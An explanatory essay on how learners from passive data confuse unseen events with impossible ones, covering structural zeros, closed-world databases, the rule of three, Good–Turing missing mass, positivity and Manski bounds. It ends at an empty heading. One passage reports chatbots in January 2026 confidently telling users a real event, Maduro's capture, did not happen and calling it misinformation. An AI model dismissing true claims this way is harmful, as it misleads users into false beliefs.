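# Mistaking never-observed for impossible in what AI systems learn from passive data

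## What is the difference between never observed and impossible?

An event that never appears in a dataset may be impossible, or it may be possible but not yet observed. A machine-learning system that learns from records of what happened, without trying anything itself, often cannot distinguish these cases. It may then treat the missing event as something that cannot happen, cannot be done or is not allowed. This problem affects language models that learn from text, robots that learn from logs and video, and any system that infers the rules of a place from how people behave there.

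A hospital's delivery robots might carry supplies between wards and send their positions to a central log. After a year, the log holds many thousands of trips, but none through a certain corridor on the second floor. There could be four explanations for this. A wall may block the corridor. Robots may enter it very rarely, say once in fifty thousand trips, and by chance none did that year. Robots may never have tried to enter, because a hospital rule forbids it or because the corridor is never on their shortest route. Or robots may use the corridor regularly, but the wireless signal there is too weak for their positions to reach the log.

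The log is identical in all four cases, but a route planner should behave differently in each. If a wall blocks the corridor, the planner has nothing to plan for there. If only a rule keeps the robots out, the corridor is still passable, which matters when a fire blocks the other routes. If the problem is the signal, an unlogged robot may be in the corridor right now.

Ecologists face the same problem when they count insects on plants. In *What does a zero mean?*, Blasco-Moreno, Pérez-Casany and colleagues (2019) distinguish three reasons for a zero count: the insect never feeds on that plant species, it does but is too scarce to reach every plant, or the observer missed it or looked in the wrong season. They add that the distinction is not always clear. A zero on a plant the insect never feeds on may be a fact about the insect or a flaw in the study design, depending on what the study set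 out to test. Data on human actions can also be missing because people chose not to try something. In *Bounding interventional queries from generalized incomplete contingency tables*, Lodato, Iyer and To (2025) give the example of aggressive treatments for elderly patients. Doctors may have no data on these cases because collecting it would be unethical, yet these can be the cases they most want to know about.

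### Structural and sampling zeros

Statisticians have names for part of this distinction. A contingency table counts how often each combination of two or more properties occurs. A zero in the table is a *structural zero* if the combination cannot occur, and a *sampling zero* if it can occur but is missing from this sample. In *Incomplete Tables, Separability and Collapsibility*, Andersen (1994) describes the difference using the expected count, which is zero for a structural zero and positive for a sampling zero. He requires the analyst to know the structural zeros in advance.

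The documentation for the statistics program SAS includes a table with both never-observed and impossible events. It covers 220 displays among six squirrel monkeys. The rows show which monkey displayed, and the columns show which monkey it displayed to. A dash marks each cell where a monkey would have to display to itself.

| Active monkey | r | s | t | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | – | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
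| s | 29 | – | 14 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | 38 | 2 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| w | 9 | 25 | 4 | 6 | 13 | – |

One monkey cannot take both roles in the same interaction, so the six dashes are structural zeros. The analyst chooses to treat the other empty cells as sampling zeros by setting an option in the program, but the counts don't require that choice. Monkey t never displayed to anyone, and the table doesn't show whether it was unable to or might have done so in another month. A textbook passage, *The Problem of Zeros*, allows for this uncertainty by describing sampling zeros as cells where other counts are possible "at least as far we know". Labelling a zero as structural or sampling requires knowledge about monkeys, hospitals or surgery that the table does not contain.

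*Zero Cells* (Junker, 2007) points out that a sampling zero eventually fills if the sample keeps growing, but this can be slow. In Junker's example, a test of ten true-or-false questions has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible answer sheets, many of them with a probability of one in a thousand or less, so it would take a great many students to see every one. With thirty questions, there are more than a billion possible answer sheets.

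Junker also describes a zero that looks structural even though the events are real. Suppose biologists trap animals twice, catching 11 both times, 34 only the first time and 43 only the second. The cell for animals that escaped both times is blank because nobody could count them, and statisticians also call this a structural (or "fixed") zero. If the two rounds of trapping are independent, the best estimate for that cell is 34 × 43 / 11, or about 133 animals, more than the 88 that the biologists saw. (The three known counts cannot test whether the rounds were independent.) In a taste test, by contrast, any estimate for the cell of people who prefer Cola A to Cola A would be meaningless. It is therefore safer to reserve "structural zero" for events that cannot happen and to put events that escape recording in a separate class, as with the corridor and its weak signal.

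### Passive data and what a learner builds from it

*Passive data* are records of what happened, collected without the learner choosing what to try. The robot log is passive in this sense even though it includes every command the robots received, because the planner that later learns from it issued none of them. Some authors use the term more narrowly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), for example, uses it only for observations without any record of the actions behind them, such as ordinary video.

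A *transition* is a step from one state of the world to the next, usually after an action. For example, a robot at a junction turns left and is now in the corridor. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what happens next, often given an action. Zhu's definition is wider and includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes or actions with probability above zero, and both the data and the model have one. The mistake occurs when a model's support shrinks to what the data happened to include, although the world allows more.

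*Conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another, distinguishes an outcome that never followed an action from an action that was never tried. Suppose ten thousand robots turned left at the junction and none reached the ward. The share that arrived is 0 out of 10,000, which is informative. If no robot ever turned left, the share is 0 out of 0, which is undefined. Lodato and colleagues show the same thing in a table of ten patients with no 16-year-old of one gender, so the obesity rate for that group is undefined. They treat the missing counts as unknowns instead of guessing them, and work out the lowest and highest answers consistent with everything else. In their worked example, on what would happen to obesity if everyone had good eating habits, the bounds at first run from 0 to 1, so the data alone don't narrow the answer. The bounds tighten only after they assume that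 the unseen cases are few. The gap is a failure of *positivity*, the condition that every action of interest has some chance of being taken in every relevant situation.

### Closed and open worlds

Computer scientists faced this question early, in work on databases. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named two conventions for interpreting a missing entry. The *closed-world assumption* treats whatever is not stated or derivable as false, while the *open-world assumption* treats it as unknown.

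Reiter's example of a sensible closed world is an airline's list of flights. If the list has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a traveller may conclude that the flight does not go there. The open-world reading can give useless answers. Reiter imagines a database of four teachers and three students that lists who teaches whom, and asks which teachers do *not* teach student B. Two teachers have no entry for B, but under the open-world assumption the answer is an empty list, because the database does not record that they do not teach B. To get the expected answer, someone would have to enter every negative fact too, and in most domains the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones.

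The closed-world assumption is convenient, but as Reiter states, it presumes total knowledge of the domain. An airline can meet that condition because it decides which flights exist and writes the list. A robot log, a collection of web pages or a year of hospital records meets it only by luck. The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a database contains the statement that a robot took either the east or the west corridor, but not which. Neither "east" nor "west" can be derived from the database, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the original statement. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a large class of databases, roughly those whose rules never leave such alternatives open. The proof does not show that those databases are complete.

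### How finely one describes events

Whether something counts as "never observed" depends on how it is described. "A robot crossed the second floor" may occur thousands of times in the log, while "robot 7 crossed it at 14:03 on a Tuesday with two kilograms of saline" occurs once or never. Lodato and colleagues remove an empty row from their patient table by merging the 15- and 16-year-olds into one age group. They could also have added rows of zeros, again without changing anything about the patients, by listing ages that no patient had.

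Language is the standard example. Linguists often say that virtually every sentence a person utters is new in the history of the world. Ring (2025), in *Are most sentences unique?*, checked this by counting exact matches in collections of text and found the claim too strong. Unique sentences are often the majority, but the share depends heavily on genre, and repeats are common enough to matter. Longer stretches of text are more likely to be new. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), which used Wikipedia articles, 6% of the word pairs and 31% of the word triples in fresh human text had never occurred in the training text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) estimates that almost every run of 23 or more tokens (words or pieces of words) should be new if most words are not fully predictable from those before them and the text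 does not overlap with the training data.

A language model that gave probability zero to every sequence it hadn't seen would rule out most of what people will go on to write. Every useful learner has to generalise, which means treating some things it never saw as possible because they resemble things it did see. But resemblance can also make something impossible seem possible. Robots have driven down hundreds of corridors, so "a robot enters a corridor" describes a common event in the log, but a wall could still block this particular corridor.

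### Two opposite errors

A learner can therefore go wrong in two ways: it can treat the unseen as impossible, or treat the impossible as possible. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, offer a definition that catches both. For worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, a model has recovered the world if, after any valid sequence of events, it gives positive probability to exactly those next events that the rules allow:

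m(a | s) > 0 if and only if a is possible after s,

where m(a | s) is the probability the model assigns to event a after sequence s. A possible event with probability zero breaks the condition one way, and an impossible event with positive probability breaks it the other way. Real networks seldom output an exact zero, so Vafa and colleagues count an event as accepted only if its probability exceeds a small threshold, 1% in their main tests.

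It is easy to avoid one error completely by accepting the other. Vafa and colleagues describe a variant of the game Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven never rules out a legal move. But its probabilities don't depend on the board, so it keeps proposing columns that are already full. If the columns are a thousand discs high, its next move is still legal in more than 99% of positions, so a casual test would rarely reveal the problem.

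Both errors can concern outcomes, actions or norms. In the hospital, the outcome is what happens to a robot that enters the corridor, such as whether it reaches the ward. The action is entering the corridor, which the robot may or may not be able to do. The norm is whether the robot is allowed to enter. Knowing one of these doesn't settle the others. A robot can be able to enter a corridor that a rule closes to it, and a corridor that no rule mentions may still end in a wall.

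In January 2026 some chatbots treated a real event as false because it was missing from their training data. Hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports that the model's training data ended in September 2024, and that Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested to the user that such claims probably came from misinformation. These answers confidently pushed a reader with a true belief towards a false one. Old data are only part of the explanation. Two days after the raid ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly, which led CJR to blame unreliable decisions about when to search. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Claude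 and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake. A system therefore need not deny an event missing from its training data, but it will if it answers from that data alone and treats anything absent from it as false.

Vafa and colleagues found the opposite error in a city-sized version of the corridor log. They trained networks to predict the next turn of taxis in Manhattan, where the map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks' top prediction was almost always a legal turn. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a network's routes, it contained streets pointing in physically impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. These flaws led to failures when the network had to take detours. For one network trained only on shortest routes, 99% of trips were valid without interference. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked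 lowest, that fell to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) changes the interpretation of part of this result by looking inside the networks instead of judging them by their routes. The network trained on random walks through the city held a good map, even though its reconstructed map had looked strange. Given an intersection and a legal move, a simple readout of its internal activity found the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time. Its illegal turns came mostly from losing track of its position on long, unfamiliar trips, and strengthening its internal signal for the current position made them rarer. For the network trained on shortest routes, the same readout succeeded only 23.5% of the time. That network completed none of the trips in a severe detour test, while the random-walk network completed 63.1%.

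The random walker was also a larger network and had about thirty times as many routes to learn from, so the kind of data was not the only difference. A third network was as large as the random walker and learned from a third as many routes, all of them close to shortest. It did no better than the small one, with 12.2% on the readout and 0.2% on the detours. Size, at least, does not explain the gap, and Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the kind of data matters most. Taxi routes that are always close to shortest contain little information about where the other turns lead.

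## When is absence from the data evidence of impossibility?

If an event is missing from a dataset, that is evidence of impossibility only to the extent that the event would have appeared if it were possible. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability after new data, makes this exact. Suppose an event is either impossible or happens at some rate r, and the data cover n independent chances for it to happen. An impossible event is certain to be missing. A possible event is missing with probability (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. The odds that the event is impossible therefore change as follows:

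odds after = odds before × 1 / (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>

With even odds at the start and 100 chances, the results are:

| Rate if the event is possible | Probability of seeing none in 100 chances | Probability that it is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 52% |
| Any rate, but no chance to see it | 100% | 50% |

The last row covers the hospital corridor where the wireless signal is too weak for logging. It also covers a corridor that no robot ever tried to enter, because n is zero there.

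For rare events, the result depends almost entirely on n × r, the expected number of occurrences. An event ten times rarer needs ten times as many chances to give the same evidence, so 1,000 chances at a rate of 0.1% again give 73%. If robots use the corridor once in 50,000 trips, a log of 10,000 trips without it raises the probability of a wall only from 50% to 55%.

The calculation depends on the starting probability that the event is impossible and on r, the rate at which it would occur if possible, and the data supply neither. If the starting probability is 1% and r is 1%, 100 observations without the event raise the probability of impossibility to 2.7%. Someone who knows nothing about r might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of seeing no events in 100 observations if the event is possible is then 1 in 101, and a starting probability of 50% rises to 99%. But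 that assumption treats most possible events as common, which is badly wrong for sentences, rare accidents or little-used corridors. A learner that expects possible events to happen often can therefore mistake unseen events for impossible ones.

### Whether anyone would have noticed

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the popular motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false if someone has looked for the evidence. If a bear's visit makes tracks in the snow more likely, then finding no tracks must make a visit less likely, though it may still be probable.

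The argument that clean snow means no bear fails if nobody looks at the snow, because the chance of seeing tracks is then about zero whether or not there is a bear. It also fails if a friend staying in the cabin always covers the tracks up. Tracks are still good evidence of bears in general, but someone who knows about the friend can learn nothing from clean snow.

People sometimes check this condition directly. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes a shopper who smells no durian, a very pungent fruit, and sniffs a mandarin to make sure her nose is working before concluding that the shop has none. A route planner that has only last year's log can't run the equivalent check by sending a robot into the corridor to test the signal.

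The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of AI models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers, and asks how strongly this favours a low rate of harm over a rate twice as high. If the higher rate is 1%, the clean result shifts the odds by a factor of about 14. If it is 0.1%, the factor is 1.3, and if it is one in 100,000, the odds barely change. Clean tests therefore provide the least evidence about the rarest harms. Both rates in Kaur's comparison are above zero, so even a large shift would not show that the model cannot produce a harmful answer.

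A well-chosen test can give much stronger evidence than a large one. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones. A single failed attack then shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of nine. The same shift would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. If the attack succeeded 90% of the time on both kinds of model, a failure would not be evidence either way.

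### The rule of three

Another approach avoids guessing the rate and asks how high it could be, given that the event never happened. One looks for the rate p at which n blanks in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: if an event never happened in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

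For smaller samples, the equation can be solved exactly. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on testing AI evaluators, reports no false alarms among 20 components and gives an exact upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, compared with 15% from the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for AI evaluation, lists the number of clean trials needed to bring the limit below different targets: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

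When an event never occurs in n independent trials, the rule of three puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on its rate. If the true rate were above that limit, fewer than 5% of samples of that size would contain no events. The limit shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero, and a rate of exactly zero always fits the data too. The rule therefore can't distinguish structural zeros, where the event is impossible, from sampling zeros, where it is possible but wasn't observed. If a robot never enters a corridor in 10,000 trips, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which is fifteen times the rate of a robot that enters once in 50,000 trips.

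We can multiply the (1 − p) terms together only if the trips are independent. If the log contains 1,000 trips because robots made 100 different trips ten times each under identical conditions, there are only 100 independent chances, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.3%.

The rule also assumes that the process does not change. If the trips are independent but the rate drifts during the year, the limit still holds for the average rate over that year. It doesn't hold for next year, when the hospital may have opened a new wing or changed its delivery schedule. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* places the same condition on its own limit, which is not guaranteed to hold for unseen classes of component or changed conditions.

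*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because its results become more pessimistic when people combine several limits. Suppose an engineer lists ten failures, at most one of which can happen per trial, and sees none of them in 1,000 trials. Adding the ten limits gives an upper limit of 3% on the chance of any listed failure per trial. Applying the rule once to the whole list gives 0.3% from the same trials.

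This shortcut works only if the engineer wrote the list before seeing the sample. The category "everything that did not appear in the sample" has a count of zero by definition, however probable it is, so estimating its probability requires another method.

### Missing mass

The *missing mass* is the total probability of everything that has not appeared in the sample. In an example from *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017), the possible letters are a, b, c and d, and the sample is "b c b". The missing mass is then the probability of a plus the probability of d.

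The standard estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of kinds not yet seen, is the *Good–Turing estimate*. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 40 kinds appear exactly once in 1,000 observations, the estimate is 4%. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

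We can see why by removing each of the 1,000 observations in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 999. Exactly 40 observations are the only one of their kind, so 4% would have been new. If the observations are independent draws from the same source, the next one has about the same chance of being new.

How accurate is this? On average the estimate is off by at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points here, but any single sample can miss by more. Rajaraman and colleagues calculated the expected squared error for large n as approximately

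(1/n) × [2F<sub>2</sub>/n + (F<sub>1</sub>/n)(1 − F<sub>1</sub>/n)]

where F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub> are the expected numbers of kinds seen once and twice. With 40 kinds seen once and, say, 20 seen twice, the typical error is about 0.9 percentage points. For the least favourable distribution the expected squared error lies between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, which means a typical error of about 2.5 points in 1,000 observations. They also proved that no estimator can get its worst case below about 0.25/n, so there is limited room for improvement.

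Guarantees that hold with high probability are harder to get. At 95% confidence and with n = 1,000 observations, an older bound that Rajaraman and colleagues quote allows an error of more than 200 percentage points, so it doesn't constrain a quantity between 0 and 100%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the estimate to facts that occur once in training data, uses a later result about the missing mass itself. The probability that the missing mass is more than ε above its average is at most e<sup>−nε²</sup>, and the same bound applies to its being more than ε below. With 1,000 observations, a gap of more than 5.5 percentage points in a given direction therefore has a probability of at most 5%.

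The missing mass measures how complete the record is, not which unseen events are possible. A missing mass of 4% might consist of 100 kinds of event with a probability of 0.04% each or 40,000 kinds with a probability of one in a million each, and impossible events add nothing to it. If the missing mass is tiny, someone who makes the closed-world assumption will rarely be wrong about the next observation from the same source, but they could still be wrong about the corridor.

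The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to the output of language models, grouping texts by their syntax. Paraphrases then count as different kinds, so more kinds appear only once and the estimate rises. The paper therefore treats its results as upper bounds.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to states that a dataset covers thinly, such as those with fewer than five examples. In motion-sensor data, they divided 14 activities into 78 states by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. In data from 275 hospital admissions, they calculated that about 95% of the probability was in states with fewer than five examples. This is weak evidence about unseen states, however, because they calculated their results from observed frequencies, which give every unseen state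 a probability of zero, so the 95% covers only rare diagnoses that did appear.

### Sequences of dependent states

In many passive records, each state depends on the one before. For example, a robot that logs its position every second is usually in the same room as it was a second earlier. The simplest model of such a sequence is a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. For a Markov chain, the missing mass is the long-run share of time that the chain spends in states missing from the record.

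*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows that the Good–Turing estimate can fail completely here. Its example is a "sticky" chain that usually stays where it is and occasionally jumps to a state picked at random. Suppose a robot moves this way among 1,000 rooms, with a 1% chance of jumping each second. In 1,000 seconds it will visit about 11 rooms, so the true missing mass is about 99%. But it stays in most rooms for many seconds, so hardly any room appears exactly once in the log, and the Good–Turing estimate averages below 1%. A longer log doesn't fix the problem if the number of rooms is larger still.

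A planner that relied on this estimate would treat nearly the whole building as already seen. The next second of data would seem to confirm this, because the robot really does have only about a 1% chance of entering a new room in any one second. That chance is low because the robot seldom moves, even though almost every room is still new to it.

Pananjady and colleagues correct the estimate with a *windowed* Good–Turing estimator. For each observation, it also leaves out the neighbouring ones and checks whether the same state appears anywhere in the rest of the record. The window should be much longer than the chain's *mixing time*, roughly the time it takes for the starting position to stop mattering. Leaving out the seconds just before and after an observation removes repeats that occur only because the robot is standing still.

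The new estimator's expected squared error shrinks in proportion to the mixing time divided by n, apart from a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of states. Very roughly, 1,000 seconds of data with a mixing time of 100 seconds are equivalent to ten independent observations. The guarantee requires a chain that can eventually reach every state from every other, so it doesn't cover rooms that the robots' current rules would never send them to, however long the log is.

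### How the sample was selected

Two identical samples can support different conclusions if people collected them in different ways. Suppose explorers on another planet want to know which rocks contain a valuable substance, and the twelve they have that contain it are all small. If their robot can only pick up small rocks, the sample provides no evidence about large ones. But if the robot used a detector that responds to the substance in rocks of any size, the absence of large rocks is informative. If half of all rocks were small and size made no difference to whether a rock contained the substance, the chance that all twelve would be small is 1 in 4,096.

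Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, tested whether people reason this way. They called selection by type *category sampling* and selection by the substance *property sampling*. In their Bayesian model, a filter determines which observations can reach the learner, and the learner compares hypotheses only on those observations.

In the first experiment, 100 students saw 20 small birds with "plaxium blood" and estimated how many other animals had it. Some heard that the expedition only had time to sample small birds (category sampling), and others that it sampled only animals that had tested positive for plaxium (property sampling). The second group gave lower estimates for other animals. Hayes and colleagues then showed some participants five other animals without plaxium. This clearly lowered estimates under category sampling but not under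 property sampling, where the absence of other animals from the sample had already suggested the same conclusion.

The second experiment used the rocks and had 225 online participants. The groups did not clearly differ after two rocks, but they differed strongly after six and more strongly after twelve. The calculation above predicts this pattern, because two small rocks in a row could easily occur by chance (1 in 4), while twelve are much less likely to.

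An absence should also count for less if the missing things are rare anyway, so the model predicted that rarity would change the gap between the two sampling groups. The third experiment, with 789 participants, told some people that small rocks outnumbered large ones by about six to one, and others the reverse. Rarity affected people's answers overall, but there was no clear evidence that it changed the gap. Three similar experiments did not show this effect either. The fourth experiment, with 423 participants, used a ratio of about 25 to one and added a screen that showed it as two columns of rocks. This time the predicted effect appeared, and when large rocks were rare, how the sample was selected no longer made a clear difference to judgements about the largest ones.

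Hayes and colleagues suspect that people had overlooked the ratio when it was less prominent. But they changed both the ratio and its presentation, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The ratio matters however it is presented, because if large rocks were as likely as small ones to contain plaxium, the chance of nine small rocks in a row would be 25% with six small rocks for every large one and 70% with 25.

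Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, examined the role of expectation more directly, with two experiments that varied how surprising an absence should be. In a task resembling the computer game Minesweeper, participants inspected some locations in an area and judged whether someone had cleared it of mines. Ten empty locations would be very surprising in an uncleared area if mines usually lie under half of all locations, but not if they lie under one in a hundred. Participants treated some absences as coincidence and others as a sign of a real pattern, broadly as a simple Bayesian model predicted. Unlike Hayes and colleagues, they did not test how the method of selection changes the effect.

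Language learners face the same question about sentences they never hear. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, taught adults a small artificial language in which one verb appeared 18 times in one word order and never in another. One group heard the correct sentences from a speaker of the language. The other group classified the same sentences as grammatical or not and received feedback. People who learned from the speaker overwhelmingly judged the missing word order ungrammatical, while most people in the classification group accepted it.

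The first experiment had only 22 participants, but two more experiments showed the same pattern. The speaker groups also heard some incorrect sentences from a child who didn't know the language. When Hsu and Griffiths left out these sentences in a further experiment, the difference was only marginally significant, so the incorrect sentences may have made people stricter in general.

The participants also had to produce sentences. Most of the classification group accepted the missing word order, but they used it in only 20% of their sentences with that verb, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they used it. A learner can therefore consider something possible and still rarely produce it, so we can't tell what it rules out just by counting what it produces.

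## Why can passive data not settle what an untried action would do?

If nobody ever took an action, the data contain no trials of it, so the rule of three gives no limit on how often it would succeed. A longer log of the same behaviour doesn't help. Someone who wants to know what the action would do has to try it, accept a range of possible answers, bring in an assumption from outside the data or ask a different question.

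### Observing an action and choosing it

*Observing* an action means recording what happened when someone took it for their own reasons, while *intervening* means setting the action from outside, regardless of those reasons. Statisticians write Y(a) for the outcome that would follow if someone set the action to a. The average of Y(a) can differ from the average outcome in the records where the action was a.

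Suppose a hospital's log contains 200 trips in which a robot used a lift, and 190 of them (95%) succeeded. But staff sent robots to the lift only when a colleague was there to hold the door. A planner that sent every robot to the lift would be intervening, and its success rate could be far below 95%. The colleague's presence is a *confounder*, something that affects both the choice of action and the outcome.

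The usual remedy is to record the confounder and compare only trips that share it. Here that reveals another gap, because no robot in the log ever used the lift alone. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, explain that adjusting for more variables may reduce confounding but also makes it less likely that the data cover every combination of action and situation.

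### Positivity

Positivity rules out such gaps. For each relevant action a and situation x, it requires

P(A = a | X = x) > 0

In the lift example, the probability of using the lift is zero when nobody is at the door, so positivity fails there.

Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, say the assumption is violated when subgroups "rarely or never receive some treatments of interest". In a *practical* violation, the action has some chance of occurring, but the sample contains few or no cases. In a *structural* violation, the chance is zero. More data of the same kind will eventually fix a practical violation but never a structural one.

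*Positivity* (2022) gives the example of penicillin for hospital patients with a known penicillin allergy. Doctors avoid giving these patients penicillin, so hospital records contain almost no information about its effects on them. Their probability of receiving it isn't strictly zero, because medical mistakes happen, but the paper still allows that positivity is structurally violated for these patients. Judging whether such mistakes are common enough to learn from requires medical knowledge.

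Authors disagree about whether an intervention must be impossible for its absence from the data to count as "structural". *Addressing Positivity Violations in Continuous Interventions through Data-Adaptive Strategies* (Bao and Schomaker, 2025) reserves the word for inherently impossible interventions. Koo and colleagues apply it to anything outside the support of the population's behaviour. An open corridor that the robots' software never selects is a structural violation under Koo's definition but not under Bao and Schomaker's. Koo's definition identifies the gaps that more passive data cannot fill, but an action in such a gap may still be possible, as giving penicillin to an allergic patient is.

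### Two worlds with the same log

We can prove that the data don't contain the answer by describing two worlds that would produce the same log. Robots can deliver supplies by route A or route B, and so far they have always taken A, which succeeds 70% of the time. The two worlds are identical except that B always fails in the first and succeeds 90% of the time in the second.

If the visits are independent, the probability of a particular log is a product over its visits:

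P(log) = ∏ P(x<sub>i</sub>) × π(a<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) × P(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the situation on visit i, a<sub>i</sub> is the action, y<sub>i</sub> is the outcome and π is the policy that the robots followed. The two worlds differ only in P(y | x, B). Since π(B | x) is zero, any log that includes B has probability zero in both worlds. All other logs contain only A, so P(y | x, B) does not appear in the product. Every log therefore has the same probability in both worlds.

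By Bayes' rule, the log does not change the odds between the two worlds. Any method of estimating B's success rate from the log will also produce the same estimates, with the same probabilities, in both worlds. A method that always estimates 0% is right in the first world and off by 90 percentage points in the second. Always estimating 45% is off by 45 points in each, and no method can keep its average error below 45 points in both. This is true however many visits the log records.

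*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theoretical paper on multi-step reasoning, proves a general version of this result and concludes that the problem is "not repaired by more samples from the same policy". Solving it requires either an assumption that links the untried action to tried ones or an intervention that gives the untried action some chance of occurring.

If robots had taken B at random just once in every 1,000 visits, a log of 10,000 visits would contain about ten attempts. In the second world, the chance that all ten failed would be one in ten billion, so the log would almost certainly show which world produced it.

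A trained model still outputs a prediction for B, but that prediction can be wrong even if the model fits the log perfectly. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives a small example. A patient's first measurement is 0 or 1, and treatment adds 1 to the second measurement, but no patient in the data receives treatment. One formula fits every record by predicting that the second measurement equals the first for untreated patients and is 0 for treated ones. If doctors then treat everyone, the true values are 1 and 2, but the formula predicts 0 for every patient.

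### Worst-case bounds

Although the log can't determine B's success rate, it can limit the success rate of a policy that uses B only some of the time. Suppose a new policy would use A on 80% of visits and B on 20%, and that the choice does not depend on how difficult the visit is. Its success rate is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (success rate of B)

The first part is 56%. B's success rate must lie between 0 and 100%, so the second part adds between 0 and 20 percentage points. The new policy's success rate is therefore between 56% and 76%. Statisticians call these limits *Manski bounds*, after the economist Charles Manski, and call the approach *partial identification* because the data narrow the answer to a range but not to a single value. Without further assumptions the range can't be any narrower, because every value in it is consistent with the log.

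The interval's width is the share of visits that use the untried action multiplied by the range of possible outcomes. Sampling error about A adds about two points at each end with 1,000 logged visits and about 0.2 points with 100,000. More logged visits reduce this error, but they don't reduce the 20 points that come from B.

| Assumption about B | B's success rate | New policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|
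| None | 0–100% | 56–76% |
| B always fails | 0% | 56% |
| B is as good as A | 70% | 70% |
| B succeeds at least half the time | 50–100% | 66–76% |
| B is within 10 points of A | 60–80% | 68–72% |

A system that scores untried actions as zero would report 56%, presenting the bottom of the range as an estimate. If B succeeds 90% of the time, the new policy would succeed 74% of the time, four points more than the old one, but the report would make it look 14 points worse. Choosing cautiously by the low end can still be sensible, as in some deliberately pessimistic offline reinforcement learning, but this rule for making decisions is not evidence of how often B succeeds.

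The same issue affects benchmarks. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) examines simulated intensive care, where AI policies may choose treatments that the underlying data don't cover. The benchmark needs a rule for these cases, such as ending the episode or imputing a value. The paper shows that these two rules give the worst and best cases for a fixed policy, so a score under either rule is one end of an interval. It also warns that the interval does not cover every error, because hidden confounding can distort estimates even for treatments the data cover if the benchmark merges patients who differ in important ways.

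Comparing two policies can be easier than evaluating either one. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026), which compares policies for choosing tools, points out that an untried action's effect cancels out of the comparison if both policies choose it equally often in the same situations. For example, two planners might each send 20% of trips by B. The first sends the other 80% by A, which succeeds 70% of the time in the log. The second sends 50% by A and 30% by C, a route that succeeds 80% of the time in the log. The second planner's success rate is higher by 0.3 × (80% − 70%), or three percentage points, whatever B's success rate is.

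When the policies differ on untried actions, the range of possible improvement can be too wide to support a decision. In the paper's 15 public runs, the cautious lower bound on the improvement was never above zero, so the method approved no automatic upgrades.

### Gaps in long sequences

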